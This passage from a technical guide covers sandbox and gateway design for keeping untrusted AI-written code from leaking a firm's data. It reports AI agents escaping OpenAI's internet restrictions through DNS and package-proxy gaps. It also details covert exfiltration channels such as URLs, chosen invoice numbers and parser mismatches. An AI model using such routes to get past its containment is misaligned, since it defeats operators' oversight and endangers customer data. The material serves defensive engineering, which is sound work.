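The firm could leave the inner zone without a resolver. Besides deleting the resolver's address from the machine's settings, it would have to make the network refuse lookups, as Vercel's deny-all mode does, because code can ignore those settings just as it can ignore proxy variables. Programs that use a web proxy can usually manage without a resolver, since they give the proxy a name and the proxy looks it up. But the gateway then has to check the name against its allowlist before looking it up, because the lookup sends the query outside even if the gateway later refuses the connection.

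A fixed table of names is nearly as strict. Operating systems can read names and addresses from a local file, so the firm can list the few machines its code needs, perhaps only the gateway and a package server. Malicious code gains little by editing this file, because a new entry supplies an address but doesn't open a route to it. But somebody has to update the table when an address changes, which is easy for the firm's own machines and impractical for a large cloud service such as S3, whose addresses change often.

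For such services, the firm can use a resolver that answers queries only for names on an allowlist and refuses all others without forwarding them. The allowlist should contain complete names where possible. If an entry covers everything under a domain, the code can make up names under that domain, and the domain's authoritative server will receive them. Gebala's list covers everything under `amazonaws.com`, where the queries go to Amazon's own servers. The same kind of entry would be much riskier for a domain whose owner lets customers run their own name servers for parts of it.

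A DNS firewall applies similar rules to lookups that pass through an existing resolver. Gebala added one to his private network, with one rule to allow Amazon's names and another to block all others. When he ran the same code again, only Amazon's names resolved. He gives the price of the basic service as $0.60 per million lookups.

A DNS firewall offers much less protection with a blocklist than with an allowlist. It blocks only lookups of domains already known to be malicious, so an attacker can register a new one. AWS also sells rules that flag lookups that seem to carry data. These might catch an attempt to send the whole table, but a single lookup containing the key provides little evidence for them to detect.

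| Remedy | Lookups that can leave | Work for the firm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resolver | None | Adapting programs that expect one | A gateway that looks up names before checking them |
| Fixed table of names | None | Updating addresses | Unsuitable for services whose addresses change |
| Resolver with an allowlist | Those for listed names | Maintaining the list | Entries that cover whole domains |
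| DNS firewall with an allowlist | Those for listed names | Maintaining the list and paying a fee | Lookups that avoid the filtered resolver |
| DNS firewall with a blocklist | Nearly all | Very little | Any newly registered domain |

The fixed table is the best choice for the running example because the assistant's code needs only two or three machines, and the firm controls all of them.

Name lookup is harder to restrict in large systems, because they need more names and more people change their settings. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's internet restrictions through a gap in its DNS filtering, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI has since added blocking controls at two independent layers, and says either would have prevented the access. It also limited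 lookups to an allowlist of domains and record types, and began deploying more tools to detect misuse of DNS.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error, which is why the two layers matter. If each layer has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, both are wrong only once in ten thousand cases. But if both take their rules from the same settings file, one mistake can disable both, and the chance of both failing rises to about one in a hundred.

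Limiting record types is a weaker measure than limiting domains, which has to provide most of the protection. DNS can return several kinds of record, including free text, and most programs need only addresses. Refusing the other kinds leaves less room for data in the answers. But BeyondTrust still exchanged messages with the AgentCore sandbox, which could request only the two kinds of address record.

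### Storage, logs and other supporting services

A resolver is one of several services that can let the code reach the internet indirectly. To find the others, the firm can draw a diagram with an arrow from one program to another whenever a request to the first can make it contact the second. If any chain of arrows leads from the untrusted code to the internet, the code has some internet access. Unlike the links in Tiros, which stand for packets, these arrows stand for requests, so the firm has to know what each service does when it receives one.

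Data can also leave a sandbox through Lampson's storage channels, such as shared files. After AWS fixed name lookups in AgentCore's sandbox, Sonrai Security found that sandboxed code could still read and write S3 buckets belonging to unrelated AWS customers. An attacker can open an AWS account, so code with permission to use S3 could exchange files with the attacker.

Sonrai Security doesn't call this a vulnerability, because AWS designed the sandbox to reach S3. Only the customer knows which storage areas it needs, and a new restriction from AWS might break jobs that depend on the present behaviour. Sonrai Security recommends VPC mode with a private connection to S3 and a policy that permits only named storage areas, so that the sandbox can reach the customer's own files but not the rest of S3.

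Package servers fetch packages from outside, and some also store information that their users supply. In ChatGPT, containers belonging to different accounts could not contact one another, but TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that they shared an internal package service, where one container could read what another had written. OpenAI has shut down that service, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session*. This channel ran between customers inside OpenAI's systems, but a flaw in a package service can also open a way to the internet, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

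A cloud machine gets its settings and credentials from a local address called a *metadata service*. This service normally has no connection to the internet, but an attacker can use its credentials to do more with other services. For example, the credentials can let the untrusted code read files in S3 that nobody meant to give it.

Unit 42 found that AgentCore's metadata service returned credentials without requiring a session token. Since 14 February 2026, AWS has required the token for newly deployed agents. This protects an agent's own program, which an attacker might trick into making a simple request but not into getting a token first. It does little for a machine that runs untrusted code, since the code can request the token itself. There, the firm needs to block the metadata address, as METR does, or attach credentials that give access to almost nothing.

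Logging can keep open a connection that the customer never requested. Unit 42 found that AgentCore's virtual machines held a pre-authorised address for uploading logs to S3 storage owned by AWS. AWS confirmed that its own software used the address and that the address allowed uploads to only one location. Outsiders could not read the logs there, so this was not itself a leak. But it showed the researchers that the supposedly isolated machine needed a path to S3, and they then tested its name lookups.

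Many companies send logs and metrics (regular measurements such as memory use or the number of errors) to a monitoring company on the internet. If the assistant's code can write a log line, it can put customer data in that line, and everyone with access to the monitoring account can read it. Authentication services may also have to contact an outside identity provider to check a login.

After the July incident, OpenAI removed many of the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then used a vast amount of computing power to run AI agents that looked for weaknesses in the environments. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", and that the vulnerabilities gave them limited internet access. OpenAI says it has installed patches, tightened the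 network restrictions and informed the vendors. It resumed training its most advanced models without internet access.

These are OpenAI's findings about its own systems. The only outside check that The Straits Times mentions concerns other weaknesses, which the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found in an earlier pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI also had far more computing power for the search than an ordinary attacker would. Still, a company has little reason to exaggerate how many of its own services were vulnerable, and even "limited" access could be enough to send out a 32-byte key.

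The result is a strong argument for having fewer services. Suppose the firm keeps eight services, and each independently has a 10% chance of containing a usable flaw. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. With four services it is about 34%, and with one it is 10%. OpenAI's experience suggests that the chance per service is much higher than 10% when the attacker can search as thoroughly as its agents did.

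A short job like the firm's doesn't need most of these connections. The host can measure processor and memory use from outside the virtual machine, so the code doesn't need to report it. Credentials can stay outside too, as with the firewall that Tuttle describes. The code can write its log to a local file, which the gateway collects when the job ends. The firm then has to check the log before release, like any other result, because the code can put customer data there as easily as in the summary.

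## How a dual-homed gateway handles a request

The gateway is the code's only planned way out once the firm has removed the route, the open resolver and most of the supporting services. It is *dual-homed*, meaning it has a network interface in each zone, and it does not forward traffic automatically. Data can cross only if a program on the gateway reads it on one side and sends it again on the other.

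### The first dual-homed gateways

Companies first built dual-homed gateways to protect their computers from strangers on the internet. *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway* (Cheswick, 1990) describes one called "arpa", which was AT&T's only official internet link for two years. Cheswick's colleague Dave Presotto had switched off packet forwarding in its kernel. To reach an outside machine, an employee connected to a program on arpa named "gate" and gave it an address. The program opened a second connection to that address and copied bytes between the two connections.

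This did little to control what left the company, because the gate program relayed anything an employee sent it to any address the employee chose. If untrusted code could use such a program, it would have nearly full internet access, even though none of its packets would cross the boundary. Turning off forwarding only guarantees that some program has to carry the data, so the protection depends on what that program refuses to carry.

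By 1994, gateways could refuse more. *Keeping Your Site Comfortably Secure* (Wack and Carnahan, 1994), a guide that the US standards institute NIST has since withdrawn, describes gateways with a separate proxy for each service, such as email or file transfer. A service without a proxy can't cross the gateway, so any service the administrator forgets stays blocked. A proxy can also refuse single commands. Some organisations blocked the file-transfer command for uploads so that employees couldn't store information on outside servers.

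The design's obvious weak point is that one machine touches both zones. Wack and Carnahan warn that an intruder who takes over the gateway could turn forwarding back on. AT&T had already moved to two machines because of this danger. The outer one, "inet", held nothing secret, and a private link connected it to an inner one, "r70". Even an intruder with complete control of inet could use only three services on r70: connections to the mail programs of approved machines, logins that required a hand-held device, and a log. The extra machine slowed file transfers to 9 to 16 Kb per second through r70, compared with about 60 to 90 on inet itself.

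Cheswick also admits that, besides arpa, AT&T had a second, unguarded connection when the Internet worm, a self-spreading program, broke out in 1988. He credits luck for the worm not coming through it.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the assistant's code wants to check a total in the customer table against invoice 17, which an outside billing company stores. The code requests `https://billing.example.com/invoices/17`, and the company requires a key with every request. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) documents an open-source sandbox for AI agents in enough detail to follow such a request through it. The proxy in Hawk, METR's test platform, works similarly.

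The request starts in a virtual machine with no network card, where a relay like METR's passes it to a proxy on the host. The untrusted code could tamper with the relay, so the proxy treats everything the relay sends as possibly hostile.

The gateway has to identify which job sent each request, because the job with the customer table may have different permissions from its neighbour, and it can't trust the code to identify its own job. Tracekit Box and Hawk give each job its own proxy, so the connection itself identifies the job. *Aegis OS* (2026), a design for running coding agents, also gives each agent its own proxy, but its sandboxes can see the sockets that lead to one another's proxies, so each connection must also include a random token that belongs to one sandbox. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a gateway that gets the sandbox's identity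 from the platform.

The proxy then checks whether `billing.example.com` is on the job's allowlist. It also asks a separate program, which the virtual machine can't reach, to approve the connection and sign a record of it. If a site isn't on the list, the request waits up to two minutes for a person to decide. Tracekit Box allows at most 16 waiting requests per job and 30 new ones a minute, so the code can't completely overwhelm the reviewer. But 30 a minute is one every two seconds, and people grow careless about approvals at much lower rates. A firm that can't spare an attentive reviewer is better off with the setting that refuses unlisted sites at once.

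The gateway looks up the site's address itself. If the name isn't on the allowlist, it does the lookup only after somebody has approved the connection, so that the lookup can't leak data before then. It rejects any answer that points to a private network, the host itself or a cloud metadata service. Otherwise, the gateway could connect the code to an internal machine through a name that looks external. The gateway then connects to the address it checked, since a second lookup might return a different one.

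The gateway now opens a new connection to the billing company, which sees a connection only from the gateway. The code's request is encrypted with TLS. The gateway can forward the encrypted bytes without reading them, or decrypt the request and encrypt it again before forwarding it. By default, Tracekit Box decrypts traffic only for sites that need one of its stored keys. The billing company's site needs one, so the gateway decrypts the request and adds the key.

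The gateway blanks out any copy of the key in the reply, in case the billing company's server repeated it. Hawk's proxy also strips cookies from replies to requests that carried a key, because a cookie could give the code its own login. Neither gateway checks whether the invoice is genuine or whether someone has planted instructions for the assistant in it.

Last, the gateway logs the request. Hawk's log records the method (such as read, write or delete), the site, the path, the result and the rule that allowed the request. METR calls this log best-effort, meaning requests can go through even if their records are lost. Tracekit Box stops the whole job if it can't save an important record, and its signatures reveal later changes to the log. Stopping seems right for the customer table, since a gap in the log could hide the one request that mattered, but it also lets a logging fault halt legitimate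 jobs.

The evidence that Tracekit Box works as described comes from its developer, Ghosh, who reports that the tool, still in its first version, passes all 13 of his end-to-end checks.

### What a packet filter can refuse

A gateway can base its decision only on the parts of a request that it can read. A *packet filter* reads the least. According to Wack and Carnahan, it can usually check the source and destination addresses and the port numbers, which identify the sending and receiving programs. The firm could set the filter to permit only packets from the code's machine to the billing company's address, say 203.0.113.20, on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. A malicious package could then no longer connect to its author's server.

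But the filter can't tell websites apart if they share an address. Vercel points out that a handful of addresses serve thousands of domains. If the billing company rents space from a large hosting provider, the rule may also let the code reach the provider's other customers. Large services also move between addresses. *Caging the Agents* (2026), on securing AI agents in healthcare, lists this as a practical difficulty, because somebody has to keep updating the rules.

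A packet filter lets the code's own packets through, which a dual-homed gateway never does. It is most useful alongside the gateway, where it can block the code from reaching anything else. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under restrictions, does this with a firewall rule that rejects any traffic from the agent or its child processes that would bypass the proxy.

### What a web proxy can refuse

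A web proxy can read the name of the site, so it can permit `billing.example.com` and refuse another site at the same IP address. Unless it decrypts TLS, it can read little else. After it checks the name and opens a tunnel, the traffic is encrypted, so it can't distinguish a request to read invoice 17 from a request to delete it.

Vercel's firewall instead reads the name from the opening messages of the TLS connection. This also works for databases such as Postgres and Redis, which don't use HTTP and whose connections a web proxy would break. Both methods rely on a name that the code supplies, which may not match the site the code is trying to reach. Anthropic warns that code may be able to reach unlisted sites this way. Tracekit Box reduces this risk by checking that the name in the TLS messages matches the one in the tunnel request, and by refusing connections that encrypt the name. For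 firms that need a stronger guarantee, Anthropic recommends a proxy that decrypts the traffic.

To decrypt, the gateway has to pose as the billing company, using a certificate it issues itself. Programs in the inner zone have to accept that certificate, and some won't. METR notes that browsers keep their own lists of trusted issuers and that some programs accept only one particular certificate for a site. Decryption also gives the gateway readable copies of passwords and personal data. Tracekit Box limits this power by creating, for each job, a separate certificate issuer that can issue certificates only for the sites whose traffic the proxy has to read.

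The gateway can read the method, path and content of each request. Hawk's ordinary rule for a permitted site accepts only three methods, all meant for reading, and at most one byte of content. Deleting an invoice uses another method, so Hawk refuses it. The firm can add a rule that permits only the path `/invoices/17`. A path can be written in several equivalent ways, so Hawk and *Aegis OS* both convert it to a standard form before comparing it with the rules. Hawk also removes any header (a labelled line at the start of a request) that some servers would treat as overriding the method or path.

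A request's method is only a rough guide to what the request does. Copying a software project with Git, the standard tool for sharing code, involves a method normally used for sending data, so Hawk allows the particular requests that copying needs at three large Git sites. Hawk still blocks uploads of changes. It is harder to stop a website from changing its data when it receives a request to read, and METR warns that its rule doesn't control what the site does then.

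A decrypting proxy can also search requests for secrets. *Aegis OS* scans addresses and up to 64 KiB of content for the keys it stores and for text that looks like common kinds of key. This should catch a key that a program includes by mistake. A malicious program can evade the scanner by changing the data into a form its designers didn't think of. The scanner would be even less likely to catch the customer table, because names and amounts look like ordinary business data.

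### What a typed interface can refuse

A *typed interface* gives the code a list of named operations, each with parameters of a fixed type, instead of general network access. For example, when the code calls `fetch_invoice(17)`, the gateway checks that 17 is a whole number and that the job may read this invoice. The gateway then writes the web request itself, sends it, and returns the date and amount from the reply. The code never supplies a site, path, header or content, so it can't misuse them.

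*AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for AI agents, replaces raw connections with operations such as FetchJSON, UploadArtifact and SendMessage. These are much broader than `fetch_invoice`. If FetchJSON accepted any web address, it would act as a web proxy. *AgenticOS* ties each operation to a manifest that describes what the task may do, and most of the protection would have to come from that manifest.

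*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for AI agents on Kubernetes, puts small servers behind the gateway to perform the operations. These servers hold the cluster credentials, so every change an agent makes to the cluster has to go through them. But the agent's machine is also allowed to contact one AI model service and the cluster's DNS resolver. Unless the administrator restricts that resolver, the design has the same DNS gap that ChatGPT and AgentCore had.

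A typed interface needs no decryption, since the gateway writes the request itself instead of reading one written by another program. But a person has to write and maintain every operation, and existing software that expects the web won't use them without changes, which is especially awkward for package installers. *A Toolkit and Methods for Internet Firewalls* describes the same trade-off in early firewalls, where proxies could isolate a network fully but were less flexible than routers because each service needed its own specially written program.

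The table shows how each kind of control handles the request for invoice 17 and some variations that malicious code might try. In each case, the firm has written its rules to permit invoice 17 and as little else as possible.

| What the code tries | Packet filter | Proxy without decryption | Proxy with decryption | Typed interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 17 | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
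| Contact a server at another address | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Has no such operation |
| Contact another site at the same address | Allows | Usually refuses | Refuses | Has no such operation |
| Delete invoice 17 | Allows | Allows | Refuses | Has no such operation |
| Read invoice 17 with customer data added to the web address | Allows | Allows | Refuses if the rule fixes the whole address | Has no such operation |
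| Read another customer's invoice | Allows | Allows | Refuses if the rule lists the invoices | Refuses if the operation checks the number |

A decrypting proxy with very strict rules comes close to a typed interface, but anything the administrator overlooks can let data out. Proxy rules apply to a complete web request, so whoever writes them has to think of every part that could carry data, while whoever writes `fetch_invoice` starts with only a single number to consider.

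### Keys that the code never holds

The billing company's key used to be in the environment where the code runs, which is where many programs get their keys. *Caging the Agents* reports that an audit of a group of AI agents found 12 keys in a startup file. The audit also found a settings file that every user of the machine could read. *Credential injection*, the method used by the firewall that Tuttle describes, keeps the key on the gateway instead.

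In Tracekit Box, the code receives a placeholder, a short label followed by 32 random-looking characters, and uses it like a real key, so ordinary software works unchanged. The gateway swaps in the real key if the request goes to the right site and the placeholder is in the right header. If the gateway finds the placeholder anywhere else in traffic it can read, it blocks the request and records the attempt. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a gateway for AI agents' tools, makes the swap only after authorising the call, so a refused call never contains the key.

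Cloudflare compares credential injection with two other methods. Giving the code an ordinary key is simplest but least secure. The code could instead receive a token that proves which job it is, and exchange the token for a key that expires quickly. A stolen key then works only briefly, but many outside services don't accept such tokens. Cloudflare sells a product for credential injection, so it has a commercial interest in favoring that method, but its reasoning is sound.

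If the 256-bit key in the running example is the billing key, a malicious package that searches the inner zone finds only the placeholder. But METR notes that the key could come back in the reply if a page on the site repeats the headers it receives. The rule should therefore name the paths on which the gateway may add the key. Tracekit Box also searches replies, which gives some protection.

The code can still use the key without seeing it. If the key allows deletion and the gateway lets delete requests through, the code can have the gateway delete every invoice. The firm should ask the billing company for a read-only key and also limit its use at the gateway. *Aegis OS* stores each key with the site, methods and paths for which the gateway may use it.

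Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a similar restriction for Git. The Git program in the sandbox sends a limited credential to a proxy with each request. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request, for instance that an upload goes only to the *branch* (the line of changes) set for this task. It then attaches the real credential and sends the request to GitHub. Code in the sandbox can't steal the real credential, but it can still upload faulty code or the customer table to the permitted branch, where anyone can read it if the project is public.

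Injection does make such misuse easier to contain. A thief can use a stolen key from anywhere until somebody notices and cancels it. Code that depends on the gateway loses its access when the job ends, and every use goes through a machine that can log it.

*aiAuthZ* ranks keeping keys on the gateway as a stronger measure than closing every other route out. This makes sense if the main worry is that an agent will bypass the gateway and use a key directly. For the firm, closing the other routes matters more, because keeping keys on the gateway does not protect the customer table.

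### Why a list of permitted sites does not stop exfiltration

An allowlist limits where requests go, but data can leave inside a request to a permitted site. Even a read request has to specify what to read, and code can put data in that part of the request. This is why METR says its read-only rule limits the method, "not what a path, query or header can carry out".

A web address can carry a lot of data, because many servers accept addresses of several thousand characters. At six bits per character, the firm's key takes up 43 characters, so it easily fits in a single address. An address of 8,000 characters can carry about 6 KB, so the whole 10 GB table would fit into roughly 1.7 million requests. At a hundred requests a second, sending them would take less than five hours.

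The harm this does depends on who can see the requests at the other end. The data would end up in the billing company's server logs. The company has no right to it, so this is already exfiltration, but the author of a malicious package would still have to obtain those logs.

The attacker's job is much easier if he can also get an account at the permitted site, as with the S3 storage that AgentCore's sandbox could reach. Employees can use the same weakness to move data out. AWS describes a developer who sets up storage in a personal account and allows uploads made with his employer's credentials. Uploads from the employer's network then go to the same storage service that the company uses every day, so an allowlist that permits the service permits uploads to both accounts.

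Allowing access to an AI company's own service can also let files out. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the security company Prompt Armor found a way to send files to another customer's account through Anthropic's service, which Claude Cowork's allowlist permitted. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent warns that allowing broad domains such as github.com may make exfiltration possible.

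Other permitted sites can pass data on. Ghosh gives the example of a public server for packages in the Go programming language, which fetches content from other servers on request. This is another case of transitive reach, but here the service belongs to an outside company and the firm can't reconfigure it.

Real allowlists contain many sites of these kinds. *Permission Denied* uses a list of 205 entries, adapted from the default list for the web version of Claude Code, in an environment meant to be hardened. Some entries cover every name under a domain. The list includes GitHub's registry for container images, where account holders can publish their own. It would take a long time to find out which entries accept uploads, relay requests or let strangers read what others have sent. The firm's job needs one outside site, which the firm can check properly.

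### Fixing the account, the operation and the parameters

If the firm has to permit a shared service, it can restrict the code to the firm's own account on that service. AWS's *Require organization membership to access VPC resources* gives a policy for this, which the firm attaches to the private connection between its network and AWS's storage. The policy requires both the caller's credentials and the storage to belong to the firm's organisation.

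The condition on the storage is the main defence against exfiltration. AWS's *Perimeter implementation* calls it the primary way to ensure that requests reach only the organisation's own resources. If the policy checked only the caller, code with the firm's credentials could still upload to the developer's personal storage. The condition on the caller blocks credentials from outside the firm, which a malicious package could bring. The policy needs to apply to the connection, because a rule attached only to the firm's own user accounts would not affect outside credentials.

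Such a policy covers only traffic that takes the private connection, so the firm has to close other routes to the same service. It also works only if AWS can tell which organisation owns each storage area. Many outside services have no equivalent setting, so the gateway has to identify the account itself.

With credential injection, the gateway replaces the key in a request with the firm's own, so the service normally treats the request as coming from the firm's account. But some services also accept keys elsewhere in a request. METR warns that such a key still reaches the service, and that Hawk's rule restricts which paths a request can use but not which account. A typed interface avoids the problem because the code can't add anything to the request.

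Sometimes a site's name identifies a single storage area, so a firewall can permit that area without permitting the whole storage service. Vercel advises closing internet access before the untrusted code starts, and gives an example of reopening it at the end for one storage area, uploading the sandbox's results there, and then closing the network completely. But a malicious program that is still running can also send data during the upload, and the firewall doesn't read what it sends. It would be safer for the gateway to collect the results, so that it can check them before release.

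The fixed operation should be the smallest one that does the job. The firm's code needs to read an invoice, so the gateway should offer only reading. Anthropic applies the same idea to writing by restricting it to one Git branch. The idea works less well for writing, because an upload can contain almost anything, while a request to read an invoice needs only a number.

The number can still carry information. If `fetch_invoice` accepts any of 100,000 invoice numbers, the code can convey about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000) through its choice of number to anyone who can see the billing company's records. Sixteen calls are enough to send a 256-bit key. No single call looks suspicious, since each asks for a real invoice.

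The gateway can restrict the parameter to the invoices that the job needs. If there are 20, each call can convey at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, so sending the key takes 60 calls. If the gateway also serves each invoice only once, the code can choose only which ones to request and in what order. There are about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ ways to do this, so the whole job can convey just under 63 bits, not counting the timing of the calls. That is too little for the full key but enough for a customer's account balance.

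The firm can remove even this choice if it knows beforehand which invoices the job needs. The gateway fetches all 20 in a fixed order and copies them into the inner zone before the untrusted code starts. The code then reads invoice 17 from a local file, and the billing company receives the same 20 requests whatever the code does.

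## When the gateway itself fails

A gateway that has copied all 20 invoices into the inner zone could disconnect from the internet until the job ends. But jobs often need something unexpected, such as another package, so gateways usually stay connected. The untrusted code can then send requests to a machine with internet access. An attacker who takes over that machine has a connection to both the inner zone and the internet, even if the firm has removed every other route between them.

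An attacker who controls the firm's gateway could send out the customer table and approve the transfer himself, because the gateway decides which results to release. He could also read the traffic it decrypts and take the keys it holds, which include the billing key and perhaps the keys of other jobs.

### Transitive reach

*Transitive reach* is access to the internet that code gains through a permitted service that itself has such access. In the firm's diagram of services, where arrows stand for requests, the simplest case looks like this:

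> untrusted code → package server → internet

The package server has an arrow to the internet because it fetches any package that it hasn't already stored.

The firm should draw this diagram once for normal operation and once for a takeover. In normal operation, a package server that fetches only from PyPI has a single arrow, to PyPI. After a takeover, the attacker can change the program that applies the server's own rules, so only the surrounding network limits which connections the machine can open. If the network allows all connections, the arrow leads to the whole internet. An administrator who draws only the first diagram will badly underestimate what a flaw in the server could do.

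### A flaw in the gateway program

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation without direct internet access got out through a package proxy that was connected to the internet. The evaluation's allowlist permitted the proxy, according to InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026), which reports an analysis by GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. GitLab concludes that permitting a destination doesn't make it trustworthy. Each permitted destination also gives the code another program to attack.

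Gateways are exposed to such attacks because they must interpret data that the untrusted code has written. They decode addresses, unpack compressed content and read file formats, and a bug in any of these steps may let the sender take control. A package server is a particularly large target because, besides passing on files, it may store uploads, manage user accounts and offer search, none of which the firm's chart requires.

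A smaller gateway tends to have fewer exploitable flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that programmers leave one such flaw in every 100,000 lines of code. A gateway of 2,000 lines then has about a 2% chance of containing one, while a package server of a million lines contains about ten. Real rates vary widely, and a short program often relies on long libraries for encryption and compression, which the firm has to include in the count.

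The firm can also put the risky steps in a separate process that has no network connection and no keys. This process reads the code's request and returns a short, fixed-format description, which the rest of the gateway checks. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the reading step then controls a process that can do very little. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar rule that OpenAI adopted after July. The rule requires stronger isolation both for untrusted code and for any software that an attack could compromise while it processes a model's output.

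### A check that reads the request differently

A gateway can let data out even if nobody takes it over. Usually one component checks a request against the rules and another carries it out. If the two interpret the request differently, the gateway approves one action and performs another.

Suppose a job is allowed to read only invoices from March 2026, and its code requests those dated 03/04/2026. The checking component interprets the date in the American format, as 4 March, and approves the request. The billing company's system interprets it as 3 April and returns invoices the job isn't allowed to see. Both components work as their programmers intended, so testing either alone would not reveal the problem.

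Web requests can be ambiguous in many such ways, which is why Hawk and *Aegis OS* convert paths to a standard form before checking them. But this helps only if the component that carries out the request uses the converted form too. The safest method is for the gateway to interpret the request once, check the result, and write a new request from it, discarding the original text. Typed interfaces work this way by design. In the example, the gateway would send "4 March 2026" with the month written out. It may still have misunderstood the original request, but it performs exactly the action it approved.

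The same problem can arise if the code changes a file after the gateway checks it but before the gateway sends it, because the gateway then sends contents it hasn't checked. The gateway therefore has to make its own copy of the file first, then check and send that copy.

### Starting without the sandbox

The third kind of failure happens before the job sends any request. A sandbox may fail to start because a component is missing or the machine doesn't grant the necessary privileges. The software that launches the job must then either stop or run the code without the sandbox.

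GitLab's platform for AI agents uses a sandbox made by Anthropic to limit which sites and files a job can reach. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, if the sandbox is missing or can't start, the platform by default runs the job without it and writes a warning in the job's log. The job can then reach anything that its host machine can reach, even if an administrator has entered a list of permitted sites.

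A warning in the log is weak protection. The job finishes normally and produces its chart, so people have little reason to open the log, and anyone who does will learn about the problem only after the code has run.

GitLab has a practical reason for this default. According to its incident record *2026-06-03* (2026), new projects with the standard settings couldn't start agent jobs in June 2026 while the sandbox was active, because the sandbox's proxy didn't support a type of connection that the jobs had begun to use. A fallback keeps customers working through faults like this one. This is reasonable for a job that handles only public code, but with the customer table, a delayed chart would harm the firm much less than a leak.

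GitLab administrators can forbid the fallback with the setting "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable" ("flows" are agent jobs). The job then fails with an error, and individual projects can't switch the requirement off. But the setting only checks that a command with the sandbox's name exists in the job's environment. A project that supplies its own environment or setup script controls what that command does, so GitLab warns that the setting can't guarantee isolation for such projects.

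This check can also be wrong, since it tests for a name and the protection depends on the program behind the name. A more reliable check would run outside the job's environment. GitLab recommends a firewall on the host machine, or a Kubernetes network policy, to limit what unprotected jobs can reach. The firm could also have the gateway deliver the customer table only after the host has confirmed that the sandbox is running, so that the code can't steal the table if the sandbox fails to start.

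### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI announced its repairs in August 2026. Its stated goal is that one compromised workload or supporting service should not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. This standard is demanding because it assumes that components will fail. A firm whose gateway can open any outgoing connection doesn't meet it, because one flaw in the gateway is enough to give that access.

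The strictest change applies to high-risk and untrusted work, which may no longer have direct or transitive internet access. According to OpenAI's August report, such work may reach only a cached internet service, and only where a specific workflow needs it. A cache stores copies of pages or packages. An ordinary package proxy also has a cache, but it fetches any missing file from outside, so the code's request causes a new request on the internet. If the service answers only from stored copies, the code can't cause such requests through it. OpenAI decides case by case whether other research work may use the service for live fetching.

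By October, OpenAI had extended the idea to what it calls an offline world, a stored, indexed collection of web content where its models can practise searching and browsing. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the models keep their browsers and coding tools inside it. The firm can do the same on a small scale by storing approved copies of its charting packages in the inner zone. Someone has to choose and update the copies, but the untrusted code no longer influences what anyone fetches.

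OpenAI also requires two separate layers of network isolation, one for the sandbox and one for the cluster of machines around it. For high-risk code, the sandbox must now be a virtual machine. If code breaks out of the virtual machine, the cluster's restrictions should still apply to it. The firm's setup also has two layers, because the container has no network interface and its host is in a subnet with no route out.

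The third change prevents workloads and compromised services from altering their own network boundaries or opening new paths out. Without it, the two layers could offer very little protection, because an intruder who takes over a service often gets its permissions, and if these include editing firewall rules, the intruder can remove the next barrier. OpenAI says it has also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced *standing privileges*, which are permissions that a program holds all the time even though it rarely needs them.

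GitLab had a small version of this problem. Its sandbox kept its settings file in a folder where the agent could write, according to GitLab's description of a proposed change, *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow*. Changing the file would not have affected a sandbox that was already running, but GitLab still treated the writable file as a security issue. Its documentation now lists a separate settings folder that the agent can't write to. OpenAI's coding agent Codex also keeps its own settings folder read-only, according to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*.

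GitLab's administrators can also control whether projects may loosen the network rules. In strict mode, a project can block more sites but can't permit any new ones. This rule makes sense for any setting that untrusted code or its authors might influence, because the worst they can do is break their own job.

The evidence that OpenAI's repairs work is mixed. In September, less than four weeks after the August report, the gap in DNS filtering let an agent out, and the October tests found further weaknesses in supporting services. OpenAI has since judged its protections sufficient to resume training, but Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) notes that this is the company's own assessment, and that OpenAI admits future models may find other gaps. The later failures came from a path that the layers missed and from services that OpenAI had kept, so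 the design principles still seem right, and there is reason to apply them more widely.

### Rules for building the gateway

The firm's gateway should be a small program, because fewer lines of code are likely to contain fewer flaws, and it should run on a machine that does nothing else. If the same machine also hosts the firm's package archive or its office files, a flaw in any of that software endangers the gateway too.

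Administrators need to be able to change the gateway's rules, but not from the inner zone. If the page for editing the allowlist accepts connections from there, the untrusted code could use a stolen password or a flaw in the login to allow any site. The firm can restrict administrative access to a third network interface or to the machine's own console.

The two zones also should not share a folder that the code can write to. InfoQ describes a weakness that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calls a "trust handoff". The agent stays within its permitted environment but changes a file that a trusted program outside later reads or runs. The trusted program then does the damage, even though the sandbox has worked correctly. The gateway should therefore copy results out of the inner zone as plain data, and no program outside should treat them as settings or instructions.

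The gateway's outgoing connections should reach only the sources it serves, which in the running example are the billing company and perhaps one package index. A separate firewall has to enforce this limit, because an attacker who controls the gateway also controls any rule set on it. With the firewall in place, the attacker could still misuse the permitted sites but couldn't send the table to their own server. This makes the takeover diagram almost the same as the diagram for normal operation.

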